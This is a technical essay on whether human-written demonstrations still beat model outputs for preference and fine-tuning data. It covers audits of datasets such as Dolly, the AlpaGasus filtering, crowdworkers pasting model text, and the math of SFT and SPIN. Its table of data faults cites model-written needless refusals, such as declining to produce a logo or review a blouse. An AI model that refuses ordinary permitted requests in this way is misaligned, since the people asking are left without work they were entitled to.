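In the same year as the news studies, Touvron and colleagues at Meta drew the general conclusion that "supervised data may no longer be the gold standard," and they thought this called for rethinking what "supervision" means. Many of them had started the Llama 2 project preferring demonstrations to reinforcement learning, which had a reputation for instability.

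*Llama 2: Open Foundation and Fine-Tuned Chat Models* argues that a model trained on demonstrations learns its annotators' careless writing, and that its performance is "capped by the writing abilities of the most skilled annotators". But during the collection of comparisons, the model sometimes produced answers that even the best annotators might not have written, and the annotators could still recognize them as good. As evidence, the paper plots reward-model scores for successive versions of Llama 2. The lowest-scoring answers gradually disappear as training moves from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning.

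That plot supports the first half of the argument better than the second. It shows later models giving fewer of the worst answers, but it compares models only with earlier models, and the scores come from a reward model. Touvron and colleagues cite two outside studies for the claim that models surpass human annotators "in certain tasks," but they did not directly compare their models' writing with that of their own annotators. Their wording, "may no longer," was about as strong as their evidence supported.

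### Summaries that people still write better

The freelancers had tied with earlier models, but *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) found that human summaries of harder material beat those of far stronger models. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. The human texts included editors' synopses of long Chinese web novels, news stories about scientific papers, abstracts of recorded research talks, and the EU's official summaries of its laws in 24 languages. A fifth dataset covered groups of news articles, with each group about one event.

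Three crowdworkers ranked the six summaries of each of 1,820 items without knowing where the summaries came from or that a person had written one of them. They ranked the human summary above any given model's 66% to 90% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. On a five-point scale, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher on coherence. Someone asked only which summary reads better might well choose one of theirs.

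Human summaries clearly won these comparisons, but if a developer turned the rankings into training pairs with the human summary always chosen, the raters would still disagree with between 10% and 34% of the labels (counting ties as half).

Liu and colleagues had five experts with doctorates score 20 sample items in each subject area, then admitted only raters whose own scores closely tracked the experts'. Of the 787 people who tried, 167 passed. During the study, they also dropped raters whose ratings drifted from the others'. Agreement was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.70 on every quality in every dataset, compared with 0.07 in the freelancer study. The difference comes partly from the screening and partly from the questions, since it is easier to agree on whether a summary is faithful than on which one is nicer. The result shows what readers with expert-like standards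 want, which may differ from what the general public wants.

LLM judges agreed with them, which is surprising because such judges had strongly favoured model text in earlier experiments. The five models served as judges, with no model scoring its own summaries, and ranked the human summary above each model's between 70% and 95% of the time. These judges were newer, and they were given the source document and scored four qualities before giving an overall ranking. Either the newer models or the different procedure could explain the change, and Liu and colleagues did not test them separately.

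Liu and colleagues also respond to the hallucination counts by pointing out that human writers often add true background that is absent from the source, which checking against the source alone counts as hallucination. They used four automatic methods that split each summary into single claims and look them up in outside sources. On average, the human summaries scored 0.04 to 0.13 higher than the models'. When they checked against the source alone, the human writers fell below the models' average only on news stories about science, where the writer's job includes explaining technical terms. This doesn't fully excuse the human writers in Pu and colleagues' test, because a true addition is still a fault if the instructions forbid it, as four of Liu and colleagues' five prompts did.

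Liu and colleagues worried that the models had seen the published human summaries during training, which could help the models score close to people, so they commissioned new ones. They gave 81 crowdworkers the same detailed instructions as the models and up to 120 minutes per summary. The workers could consult encyclopedias, papers and books but could not use AI. They wrote 120 summaries, 24 for each dataset.

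With these new summaries, the human lead grew on every dataset. Averaged over the five, it rose from 0.38 to 0.44 points in informativeness and from 0.34 to 0.39 in faithfulness, measured on the same items. Liu and colleagues conclude that contamination had hidden part of the human advantage. That is possible, but the new writers, unlike the EU's lawyers and the novel editors, also had the advantage of following the instructions that the raters' questions were based on. The increase is small either way. More notably, ordinary crowdworkers, given enough time and clear instructions, wrote summaries that scored at least as well as the professional ones that came with the datasets.

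Better prompting helped the models only a little. On 120 items, human summaries beat the average model 71% of the time on informativeness and 68% on faithfulness. When each model first listed the source's main claims and the evidence for them, those rates fell to 66% and 65%. On coherence, human summaries won only 42% of the time with either prompt.

### Professional work products

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, tested models on paid professional work, which usually takes longer than writing a summary. Professionals in 44 occupations, with 14 years' experience on average, turned their own past work into tasks. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable such as a slide deck, a spreadsheet or a legal document, and takes a professional about seven hours on average. On a public set of 220 tasks, other members of the same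 occupation compared the professional's deliverable with a model's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour. Each model made three attempts at every task, and three graders judged each attempt, giving nine comparisons per task.

The deliverable in such a task is close to an ideal demonstration. An expert made it, with plenty of time and from firsthand knowledge of the job. Even so, the graders judged 47.6% of the deliverables by Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the 2025 tests, to be as good as the professional's or better. (The paper's text also describes this result as just over half of the tasks, which doesn't match the figure.)

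By the time OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in 2026, the numbers were much higher. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives these shares of wins and ties, to which the table adds the 2025 result:

| Model | Wins or ties against the professional |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) | 47.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |

The 84.9% figure includes ties, which are not mislabelled pairs, so it is an upper limit on how often a label favouring the professional would be wrong. The true share could be a good deal lower. The professional still did clearly better on about 15% of tasks. The 2026 figures also come from a company reporting on its own benchmark and its own models, though in the 2025 test the company's graders put a competitor's model first.

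Patwardhan and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.1 did best on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 did best on accuracy, such as following instructions and calculating correctly. Claude's win therefore calls for caution, because a model could overtake professionals in the graders' eyes partly by laying out its pages better. For three of the four models examined, graders who preferred the human work did so most often because the model had not fully followed the instructions. The fourth, GPT-5, lost mainly on formatting. Prompting it to check its files more carefully raised its win rate by five points, so some of the professionals' early lead came from faults that were easy to fix.

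Two professional graders gave the same verdict 71% of the time. Graders may also have guessed which deliverable was the model's, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

GDPval's tasks suit models because each request contains all the context and the model answers once. At work, people spend much of their time finding out what the client wants, and models did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of the context. The benchmark also leaves out tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, private data or talking to colleagues. These limits make it a poor guide to whole jobs. They matter less for judging whether a professional's written answer deserves the "chosen" label, because preference tuning on single prompts also uses one written request and one response.

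Newer models don't always do better on this kind of work. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) adapted the GDPval tasks into its own benchmark, which scores models with Elo, the rating system used in chess. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was rated about 45 points below the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Under the usual Elo formula, it would win about 44% of contests between them. It also took fewer steps per task, 24 compared with 45, and may have stopped too early. The results tables in OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, include other tests of professional work but not GDPval, so the most recent figures comparing models with professionals are those for GPT-5.5 and its contemporaries.

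### Experts, crowdworkers and working conditions

Whether models write better than people seems to depend at least as much on the task and the judges as on the writers' credentials. Crowdworkers with two hours and a library beat five 2026 models at summarizing long documents, while professionals with 14 years' experience lose to or tie with models most of the time on tasks from their own jobs. In creative writing, trained readers strongly preferred trained writers to prompted models, but ordinary readers did not.

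The time writers had may also explain the different results. The freelancers who tied with Instruct Davinci spent about a quarter of an hour on each summary, and the crowdworkers who beat much stronger models had eight times as long. But the articles, instructions, raters and models also differed, and neither study varied the time alone. The seven-hour professional tasks also show that people with plenty of time don't always outperform models. A developer who can only afford quickly written demonstrations has more reason to doubt that they are better than the model's answers than one who pays for slower work, but both still need to compare the two.

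*Editing with AI* (2025) studied 432 answers to patients' questions. Doctors either wrote an answer themselves, edited a language model's draft, or told the model how to change the draft. The answers doctors wrote alone scored significantly worse on all three of the study's quality measures. They also drew 14 harmful ratings, compared with 7 for edited answers and 5 for those made by instructing the model. The doctors' own answers averaged 90 characters, about a quarter of the length of the others.

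Length probably explains much of the gap, since longer answers tend to be more complete. But doctors don't always want to send a longer answer, and those who had a draft often tried to shorten it. They also disagreed about what makes a good answer. Some wanted it tailored to the patient and in their own words, while others valued consistency between doctors. The study compares doctors working alone with doctors working with a model, so it shows that a doctor's unaided answer is a poor choice for the "chosen" side when an edited draft is available, but not that the model's unedited draft would be better than the doctor's answer.

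Experts can also contribute without writing answers. HealthBench, one of the tests covered in *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, contains 5,000 conversations about health, most of them synthetic. For these conversations, 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote 48,562 criteria, such as whether the response recognizes an emergency and sends the person to get help. A grader then checks each response against the criteria for its conversation. A physician who would type a hurried two-line reply can still list what a complete one must contain, and the list stays useful when a model's answer is better than anything the physician would have written.

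We can't tell from such scores whether models or physicians are ahead. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.4% on HealthBench Professional, a related test, and the best of the five other models OpenAI lists beside it scored 60.9%. The table includes no physicians' answers, so a physician answering the same questions might score well above 63% or well below it.

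## What audits of demonstration datasets found

A model's response can beat a human demonstration because the model writes well, or because the demonstration was poor from the day someone wrote it. A poor demonstration produces a mislabelled pair even when the model is weak, while a sound one starts to do so only as the model improves. If $F$ is the event that a demonstration is faulty, then

$$\text{share of mislabelled pairs} = \Pr(F)\,\Pr(\text{model better}\mid F) + \Pr(\text{not }F)\,\Pr(\text{model better}\mid \text{not }F).$$

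If 20% of the demonstrations are faulty, and a fairly weak model beats 80% of the faulty ones and 10% of the others, then 24% of the pairs are mislabelled, and faulty demonstrations cause two-thirds of those. With the same dataset, a stronger model might beat 95% of the faulty demonstrations and 40% of the others. In that case 51% of the pairs are mislabelled, and faulty demonstrations cause just over a third of those.

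An audit estimates $\Pr(F)$ by checking each demonstration in a sample against a list of possible faults and reporting the share that fail.

### How an audit works

*DoG-Instruct* (2023), which introduces a way to build training data from human-written documents, audited 50 random examples from each of several datasets, using a search engine to check claims. It recorded how many responses followed the instruction, how many contained factual errors, and how many examples read fluently. The work took about eight hours. Fifty examples give only a rough estimate. If five are faulty, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 21%.

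*QUEST* (2026) trains research agents on tasks that models wrote, and a single task can come with more than 100 grading criteria and 2,000 lines of checking code. Ten annotators inspected 100 of these tasks, spending over an hour on each, and found 99% of the questions and 99% of the criteria sound. The researchers had discarded many weak examples before the audit, so these figures describe the filtered set and are weak evidence of how often the models made mistakes.

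The fault rate also depends on what counts as a fault. *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (2025) used an LLM judge to check 40 model-written training answers against outside sources. The judge found clearly false or invented claims in 11 of them (27.5%). Including errors the judge was less sure of, such as a wrong accreditation body, raised the number to 16 (40%). No person checked the verdicts, and the researchers call the rates indicative.

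Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues (2023), in *Donkii*, compared original items in training datasets with corrected versions. Three annotators looked at each pair without knowing which item was the corrected one, and decided whether one was clearly better because the other contained an error. They settled their verdicts by discussion instead of majority vote, because even experts overlooked crucial details and changed their minds after talking. This left no independent verdicts to compare, so the paper could not report how well the raters agreed.

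Even where agreement figures are available, a low one is hard to interpret. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe annotators who compare some pairs of responses carefully and choose at random on the rest. On a pair where the public splits evenly, careful and random choices produce the same data. Liu, Wang and colleagues argue that companies should therefore measure whether annotators are consistent with themselves, since an expert who disagrees with an annotator may have different tastes. This gives auditors of demonstrations a reason to trust counts of wrong facts and empty answers more than counts of "low-quality" answers.

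### Crowdsourced datasets

A large group of researchers built Super-NaturalInstructions by turning existing language datasets into instructions with answers, and then reviewed one another's work. Weber-Genzel and colleagues compared the first upload of each task with the version after review. Of the 1,613 tasks they could download, 455 had at least one changed answer. Only 17 of those were tasks where all three annotators agreed that at least 90% of the changed items had contained an error.

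The share of faulty tasks is 1% by a very strict rule and at most 28% if every change fixed a mistake. Neither figure includes errors that the reviewers overlooked. The answers in this dataset average six words, so many are closer to labels than to demonstrations. The audit is a useful check on how often careful people get short answers wrong, but it gives little evidence about how often they make mistakes in a page of advice.

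Dolly 15k is much closer to what a chat assistant has to produce. More than 5,000 contributors at Databricks, a data company, wrote its 15,000 prompts and responses. *Unleashing the Power of Data Tsunami* (2024), a survey of ways to assess training data, lists faults others have reported in Dolly, including inaccurate responses, vague instructions, toxic language and bad grammar, but doesn't give rates for them.

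The best-known attempt to put a number on such datasets is automatic. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpaGasus*, asked ChatGPT to score each training item from 0 to 5 for accuracy and kept only those with at least 4.5. They developed the method on Alpaca, whose responses came from OpenAI's text-davinci-003, so their main result is about model-written data. But they also applied it to Dolly, and to a set in which GPT-4 had answered Alpaca's prompts:

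| Dataset | Who wrote the responses | Items kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | 9,229 | 18% |
| Dolly 15k | People | 2,996 | 20% |
| GPT-4 answers to Alpaca's prompts | GPT-4 | 13,721 | about 25% |

Filtering by ChatGPT's scores removed 80% of Dolly, but many of the rejected items have nothing wrong with them. One response correctly defines a bicameral legislature as "A legislative body comprised of two separate chambers," but ChatGPT gave it 4.0 because it could have included examples. Another response lists exactly seven crops grown in California, which meets the prompt's requirement of at least seven, but ChatGPT took off a point because California grows others. With Alpaca, lowering the threshold from 4.5 to 4.0 raised the number of items kept from about 9,000 to about 39,000, so the share rejected fell from 82% to 25%.

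ChatGPT also misread some answers. When asked to classify a banana as animal or vegetable, Alpaca answered "Animal: No, it's a vegetable." ChatGPT gave this 2.0, with the explanation that the answer called the banana an animal. It gave full marks to "Keeps doctor away" as the end of the proverb about the apple, missing the dropped "the". *Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems* (2024) documents similar errors by a smaller judge, Mistral-7B, which gave 5 points to a description of the singer Alan Frew that starts by calling him Andrew. A later correction step cut that score to 1. The same step gave 1 point to a nearly correct translation of a German sentence about house rules, whose only obvious flaw is that it mentions a hotel.

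In the table, the human-written responses passed about as often as text-davinci-003's and somewhat less often than GPT-4's, under the same judge and threshold. Dolly's prompts differ from Alpaca's, so this is only a rough comparison of the writers.

Chen, Li and colleagues also tested the filter by fine-tuning LLaMA models on the 9,229 Alpaca items it kept and on all 52,002. Three people compared the two 13-billion-parameter models' responses to 160 prompts. The model trained on the filtered set won 63 times, tied 64 times and lost 33 times. But it scored lower on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (46.1 against 47.9), and the 7-billion-parameter version did not improve on coding tasks. The filter had removed 88% of the items that mention a programming language, compared with 82% of all items.

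The 13-billion-parameter model trained on the filtered fifth of Dolly beat the one trained on the full set on all four benchmarks. On DROP, a test of reading and arithmetic, the score rose from 26.9 to 34.2. A model trained on a random fifth also beat the full-set model on DROP, scoring 31.6, and did slightly better on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Some of the gain therefore came from training on less data rather than from removing bad responses. The filtered fifth still beat the random one on every test, which suggests that ChatGPT's scores helped identify better responses.

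Annotators of OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations in many languages, rated the replies for spam, quality, and whether they followed the guidelines. Developers can use these ratings directly, although they reflect one community's guidelines.

Despite its faults, human-written data can still train better models than model-written data. *Under the Surface* (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 on 10,000 samples from each of four datasets. The models trained on the two human-written datasets, Dolly and Super-NaturalInstructions, scored higher than those trained on the two model-written ones, Self-Instruct and a cleaned version of Alpaca. However, the test used 1,000 samples from FLAN 2021, which researchers also assembled from existing human-made datasets, and this probably helped the models trained on similar text.

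### Curated and expert-written datasets

There is less evidence on fault rates for datasets whose makers aimed for quality from the start. LIMA, known for showing that a model can learn to follow instructions from 1,000 examples, contains 750 that its authors selected by hand and 250 that they wrote. *Unleashing the Power of Data Tsunami* describes their quality control as subjective. Choosing the examples amounted to an audit, but it doesn't show how often a second reader would find fault with the ones they kept.

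Lyu and colleagues gave LLM judges human answers to consult, most of them from No Robots, a set of human-written prompts and responses. Their results indirectly check the dataset's quality, because wrong answers should have made the judges agree with people less. On writing tasks such as poems, Llama-3.1-70B's agreement with people rose from 64.1% to 70.3% when it could consult the human answers. On open questions the check is inconclusive, because Llama's agreement fell from 58.5% to 55.3% while GPT-4's rose from 49.1% to 53.3%.

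The experiment therefore suggests that No Robots' answers are mostly sound, and leaves open how many of them a strong model would beat.

### Kinds of fault

Weber-Genzel and colleagues sorted the errors they found into six categories. The first covers outputs that don't do what the instruction asks, such as a three-letter abbreviation where the prompt wanted two letters, or code for computing an average where it wanted the average itself. Other categories include false facts and bad arithmetic, leftover noise such as an instruction copied into the answer, and prompts without enough information to answer them. The examples below come from several audits and follow a simpler scheme:

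| Fault | Example | Dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong facts | An invented score cutoff | Training set for an advice model (model-written) |
| Ignored instructions | Asked how to make spiced chai, the response names two ingredients and gives no steps | Dolly (human-written) |
| Truncation | Software cuts off the passage that contains the answer | Public Pool of Prompts (converted from existing datasets) |
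| Laziness | "Yes.", in answer to whether Seattle is a nice place to live | Dolly (human-written) |
| Needless refusal | A request for a company logo gets no output | Alpaca (model-written) |

Truncation is usually caused by the software that prepared the data, and the original response may have been good. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked tasks in the Public Pool of Prompts by how improbable the answers were according to a model, then read the twenty most suspicious. They found truncated answers, empty answers and severe spelling errors. This method finds faults efficiently, but it can't show how common they are because the sample isn't random.

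Models wrote all the refusals among these examples, including the UltraChat response that declined to review a blouse. Perhaps the person who asked for a logo should have received a description of one, but a text model that gives no answer at least doesn't falsely claim to have drawn it.

It is hard to label a demonstration as lazy because the judgment depends on what it is compared with. The answer about Seattle is useless next to any reply that gives a reason, especially since the prompt supplied several paragraphs about the city. The one-line definition of a bicameral legislature is fine until a model gives the same definition with two examples, and even then some readers would prefer the short version. A rater who reads demonstrations one at a time will therefore approve many that would lose a direct comparison.

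People and models also get facts wrong in different ways. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) starts from errors in Japanese writing, including wrong characters that sound the same as the right ones, numbers with too many or too few digits, and wrong units. The researchers looked for these errors in 245 false model answers to knowledge questions and 375 false numerical answers, and found only one. Models tended to replace a number with another of the same length, or one former prime minister with another. A reader who knows the subject will often notice a missing zero and mentally correct it, but a plausible wrong name is much harder to spot. Raters who check only for obvious slips will therefore count more errors in human text than in model text, even if both contain the same number.

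### Faults that raters miss

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI tested how many faults human reviewers overlook. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into model-written code and describe each one, so that the location of the errors was known. Other contractors, from the pool OpenAI used for ChatGPT, then reviewed the code. These reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about fifty minutes on each example, but they caught far fewer of the inserted bugs than CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model trained to critique answers, mainly those containing code. Ordinary ChatGPT, prompted to write critiques, also caught more than the reviewers did.

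The researchers next ran the critic on a large part of ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". Most of these answers were not code. Whenever the critic reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer using the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second contractor confirmed a problem that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate test without critiques, second contractors gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of the "flawless" answers.

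The 24% applies only to the "flawless" answers that the critic flagged, and the paper does not give a rate for the whole set. The gap between 24% and 6% has at least two causes. The critic picks out suspicious answers, and its critique also tells the reviewer where to look. Some of the confirmations may be wrong, because critics invent problems more often than people do, and an invented problem can persuade a reviewer.

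The answers in this test were completions from ChatGPT's training pipeline, most likely written by models, so the experiment audited human ratings rather than demonstrations. The results matter for demonstrations because people check those too, often more quickly. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors typically rated their own critiques higher than independent raters did, which is a good reason not to let people audit responses they wrote.

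Planted errors offer a way to correct an audit for what its raters miss. If raters catch a share $c$ of the planted faults and wrongly flag a share $e$ of the sound items, then an observed fault rate $o$ corresponds to a true rate of

$$\frac{o-e}{c-e}.$$

For example, if raters flag 20% of a dataset, catch 60% of planted faults and wrongly flag 5% of sound items, the estimated true rate is about 27%. The correction assumes that raters catch planted faults as often as natural ones. McAleese and colleagues found that the bugs their contractors planted were harder to spot than natural bugs that raters had already caught. If the planted faults are unusually hard to find, the catch rate $c$ is too low and the corrected rate is too high.

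### Whether people wrote the demonstrations

Audits of human data assume that people wrote it. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, tested this in June 2023 on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They paid crowdworkers $1 per summary to condense abstracts from a medical journal into about 100 words, and collected 46 different summaries from 44 workers. They then trained a classifier to detect model text, using summaries that people had written for an earlier study and summaries by ChatGPT. The classifier labelled 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) as model-written, or 15 (33%) counting only those where it was at least 98% confident.

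The sample is tiny, and the classifier was trained to recognise ChatGPT's answers to the same instructions, so it could have missed workers who used another model. However, the keystroke records support the result. Five workers typed their whole summary, and the classifier labelled all five as human. Another 13 summaries contained pasted text but had less than a tenth of their length in common with the original abstract, and the classifier labelled ten of them as model-written.

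A month later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, repeated the task with 168 workers on Prolific, a platform popular with researchers. They estimated that about a third of the summaries came from models. They then tested ways to reduce that share with 720 more workers. Asking people to summarize "in your own words" had almost no effect. Asking them directly not to use language models and showing them the abstract as an image to prevent copying lowered the estimate from 27.6% to 15.9%. Of 31 workers whose timing or pasted text clearly showed that they had used a model, only 11 admitted it afterwards.

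The summaries that came from models were better by one measure, keeping 40% of the keywords that carry an abstract's essential information, compared with 31% for the human ones. They were also much more alike. When the researchers directly told workers not to use models, the summaries classified as human kept fewer keywords. Veselovsky and colleagues interpret this as a downside of the request. Another possibility is that some of the earlier summaries classified as human had been written with a model's help.

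If a developer labels responses by source and some workers paste in model output, the "chosen" label no longer reliably means that a person wrote the response. If the pasted response came from a stronger model than the one in training, the label is probably right, but not for the reason the developer thinks. If the two models are of similar strength, the label is close to arbitrary. A fault rate measured on such a dataset combines the faults of careful workers, careless workers and whichever models were popular at the time.

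A dataset's date therefore matters. The contractors who wrote InstructGPT's demonstrations worked before ChatGPT existed, so they couldn't have pasted from it. The two crowdwork studies date from mid-2023 and cover a single task that is tedious for people and easy for models. Their researchers expected the estimates to go out of date quickly, and crowdworkers today have much better models and quite possibly face stricter checks.

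### Comparing with the current model's answer

None of these fault rates comes from comparing a demonstration with what the model in training would write for the same prompt. *HoWToBench* (2026), a benchmark of writing tasks, makes a similar comparison, but on test references rather than training data. Its researchers took 1,302 human texts with matching prompts and generated answers to each prompt with GPT-4o, GLM-4-plus and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Two experts, drawn at random from a panel of three, picked the best of the four texts. In 137 cases (10.5%), they picked a model's text.

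This rate is low compared with the roughly 30% that Yang and colleagues found for SPIN, even though each human text was compared with three models' texts at once. Against any single model, at most 10.5% of human texts lost outright. The experts agreed with each other 96.7% of the time, but two people choosing at random, each picking the human text 90% of the time, would agree about 81% of the time.

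The design favoured the human texts, because a model drafted the prompts to fit them and the experts then checked the fit. In a demonstration dataset the prompt comes first, and a crowdworker has to write a response to fit it. The three models are also old now. The researchers replaced the 137 losing texts with the experts' choices, so about a tenth of the benchmark's references are no longer the original human texts.

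A developer could run the same comparison on a training set for a little over $1,000. Estimating a mislabelling rate of around 30% to within five percentage points takes about 320 prompts. At four judgments per pair, three minutes per judgment and $16 an hour, as in Lyu and colleagues' own comparisons, that is about 65 hours of work. Tasks that need expert judges would cost much more, and noise in crowd ratings would still pull the estimate towards one half. The developer would also have to repeat the comparison after each substantial round of training, because the model's answers would have changed.

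## Why matching the demonstrations limits the model

Counting mislabelled pairs doesn't show how training on them changes a model. SFT and SPIN both move a model towards the demonstrators' mix of good and bad answers. This improves a model whose mix is worse than theirs and harms one whose mix is already better.

Suppose the people who write demonstrations for a prompt give a poor answer 20% of the time, a fair one 70% of the time and an excellent one 10% of the time. A model gives the same three answers 5%, 35% and 60% of the time. If a poor answer is worth 0, a fair one 0.5 and an excellent one 1, the demonstrators average 0.45 and the model averages 0.775.

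### The lowest SFT loss

Let $p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)$ be the probability that a demonstrator answers prompt $x$ with response $y$. For any one prompt, the SFT loss splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_y p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)\log p_\theta(y\mid x) = -\sum_y p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)\log p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x) + \sum_y p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)\log\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{p_\theta(y\mid x)}.$$

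The first part measures how much the demonstrators' answers vary, and training can't change it. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution is from the demonstrators'. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when the model gives every answer exactly as often as the demonstrators do.

In the example, a model that copies the demonstrators' mix has a loss of 0.80, while the better model has a loss of 1.39. A model that always gave the excellent answer would have an infinite loss, because it would assign zero probability to other answers the demonstrators write. SFT can therefore lower the better model's loss only by making its answers worse on average.

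This result assumes unlimited data, a model that can copy any distribution, and training that reaches the minimum of the loss. Real datasets usually contain one demonstration per prompt, so the model has to infer the mix from similar prompts, and developers stop training after a few passes through the data. Real models therefore only approximate the demonstrators' mix.

### Where a round of self-play ends

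Chen and colleagues prove that SPIN stops at the same point as SFT, even though it also trains on the model's own samples. They assume that some setting of the parameters reproduces the dataset's distribution exactly, and that the loss function $\ell$ is convex and decreasing. Under these conditions, if the current model already matches the dataset, no change to it lowers the loss. If it doesn't match, some change lowers the loss for some value of $\lambda$.

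To prove the first claim, suppose the model matches the dataset. The chosen and rejected responses then come from the same distribution, so any two texts are equally likely to appear in either order. If a changed model gives the value $z$ inside $\ell$ for one order, it gives $-z$ for the other. Because $\ell$ is convex, the average of $\ell(z)$ and $\ell(-z)$ is at least $\ell(0)$, the loss of the unchanged model.

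For the second claim, Chen and colleagues calculate the loss of a new model that copies the dataset exactly. This loss equals $\ell(0)$ at $\lambda = 0$ and initially falls as $\lambda$ rises, at a rate proportional to the sum of the two KL divergences between the current model and the dataset (one in each direction). For a small enough positive $\lambda$, copying the dataset therefore gives a lower loss than leaving the model unchanged. Neither proof depends on the quality of the responses.

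A second theorem gives the exact result of one round with the logistic loss that SPIN uses. Training on that loss amounts to learning to guess which of two texts came from the dataset. The best guess depends on how much more often each text occurs in the dataset than in the model's output, so the ideal implied reward is $\log(p_{\text{data}}/p_{\theta_t})$, plus a quantity that depends on the prompt alone. In SPIN, the implied reward is also $\lambda\log(p_{\theta_{t+1}}/p_{\theta_t})$. Setting the two equal and solving for the new model gives

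$$p_{\theta_{t+1}}(y\mid x) \propto p_{\theta_t}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}.$$

The theorem requires that the model can represent this distribution and that training finds the lowest possible loss.

In the example, the ratio in brackets is 4 for the poor answer, 2 for the fair one and 1/6 for the excellent one. The excellent answer gets the lowest implied reward because the model writes it so much more often than people do. The table shows the result of one round for three values of $\lambda$:

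| | Poor | Fair | Excellent | Mean quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Model before the round | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.775 |
| After a round with λ = 1 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| After a round with λ = 2 | 0.12 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| After a round with λ = 5 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.70 |

With $\lambda = 1$, the model matches the demonstrators' mix of answers after one round. Larger values only slow the decline toward the demonstrators' mean quality of 0.45. With $\lambda = 2$, mean quality falls to 0.59, 0.51 and 0.48 over three rounds. The same rule would help a weak model. If a model gave the three answers 60%, 35% and 5% of the time, its mean quality would rise from 0.225 to 0.45.

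Small values of $\lambda$ cause a different problem. Apart from a constant that keeps the probabilities summing to 1, each round multiplies $\log(p_{\theta_t}/p_{\text{data}})$ by $1-1/\lambda$. The log ratio shrinks over the rounds only if $\lambda$ is above one half, although Chen and colleagues describe the process as naturally converging. Their experiments used 0.1 for the first three iterations and 5.0 for the last. At 0.1 the multiplier is −9, so the model would far overshoot the demonstrators' distribution. In the example it would give the poor answer more than 99% of the time, because a poor answer is the clearest sign that a person wrote the text.

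Nothing like that happened in the experiments, presumably because two passes through the data with small steps end long before the minimum. The formula predicts the direction of training well, but not how far a real round gets.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed target distribution generated by humans "inherently imposes a ceiling on the performance of fine-tuned LLM," and suggest a target that changes over time. In their experiments, the ceiling was probably well above the model's performance, because much stronger models had written the dataset.

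Changing the loss function doesn't remove the ceiling either. In *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat SPIN as a case of adversarial imitation learning. One player learns a reward that separates an expert's behaviour from the learner's, and the other changes the learner's behaviour to increase that reward. Changing the loss function or the limits on the reward changes only the measure of distance from the expert. For SPIN with the logistic loss, that measure is the KL divergence.

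Li and colleagues note that a response in the dataset can be partly worse than the model's, and that the model can overfit to such pairs because SPIN puts no bound on the implied reward. Their method bounds the reward, which should limit how far one bad pair can move the model, but the distance is still zero only when the model matches the expert.

### How a round begins

The start of a round can be worked out exactly, even though real training stops before the end. As in DPO, every pair has a weight of one half at the first step, so the gradient is

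$$\nabla L_{\text{SPIN}} = -\frac{\lambda}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim p_{\theta_t}}\big[\nabla\log p_\theta(y'\mid x)\big]\Big), \qquad \theta=\theta_t.$$

The second expectation is zero, because the model's probabilities always add up to 1:

$$\sum_{y'} p_\theta(y'\mid x)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y'\mid x) = \sum_{y'}\nabla p_\theta(y'\mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

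Lowering the probability of one sample raises the probabilities of the others. When every response appears among the samples as often as the model writes it, these effects cancel. What remains is the SFT gradient times a constant:

$$\nabla L_{\text{SPIN}} = \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\nabla L_{\text{SFT}}.$$

Suppose the model in the example has one adjustable number for each answer, and a softmax exponentiates the three numbers and rescales them to sum to 1, giving probabilities. An SFT step changes each number in proportion to the demonstrators' share for that answer minus the model's, which is +0.15 for the poor answer, +0.35 for the fair one and −0.50 for the excellent one. On average, SPIN's first step changes the numbers in the same proportions. The excellent answer's probability would fall just as fast if the developer discarded the rejected samples.

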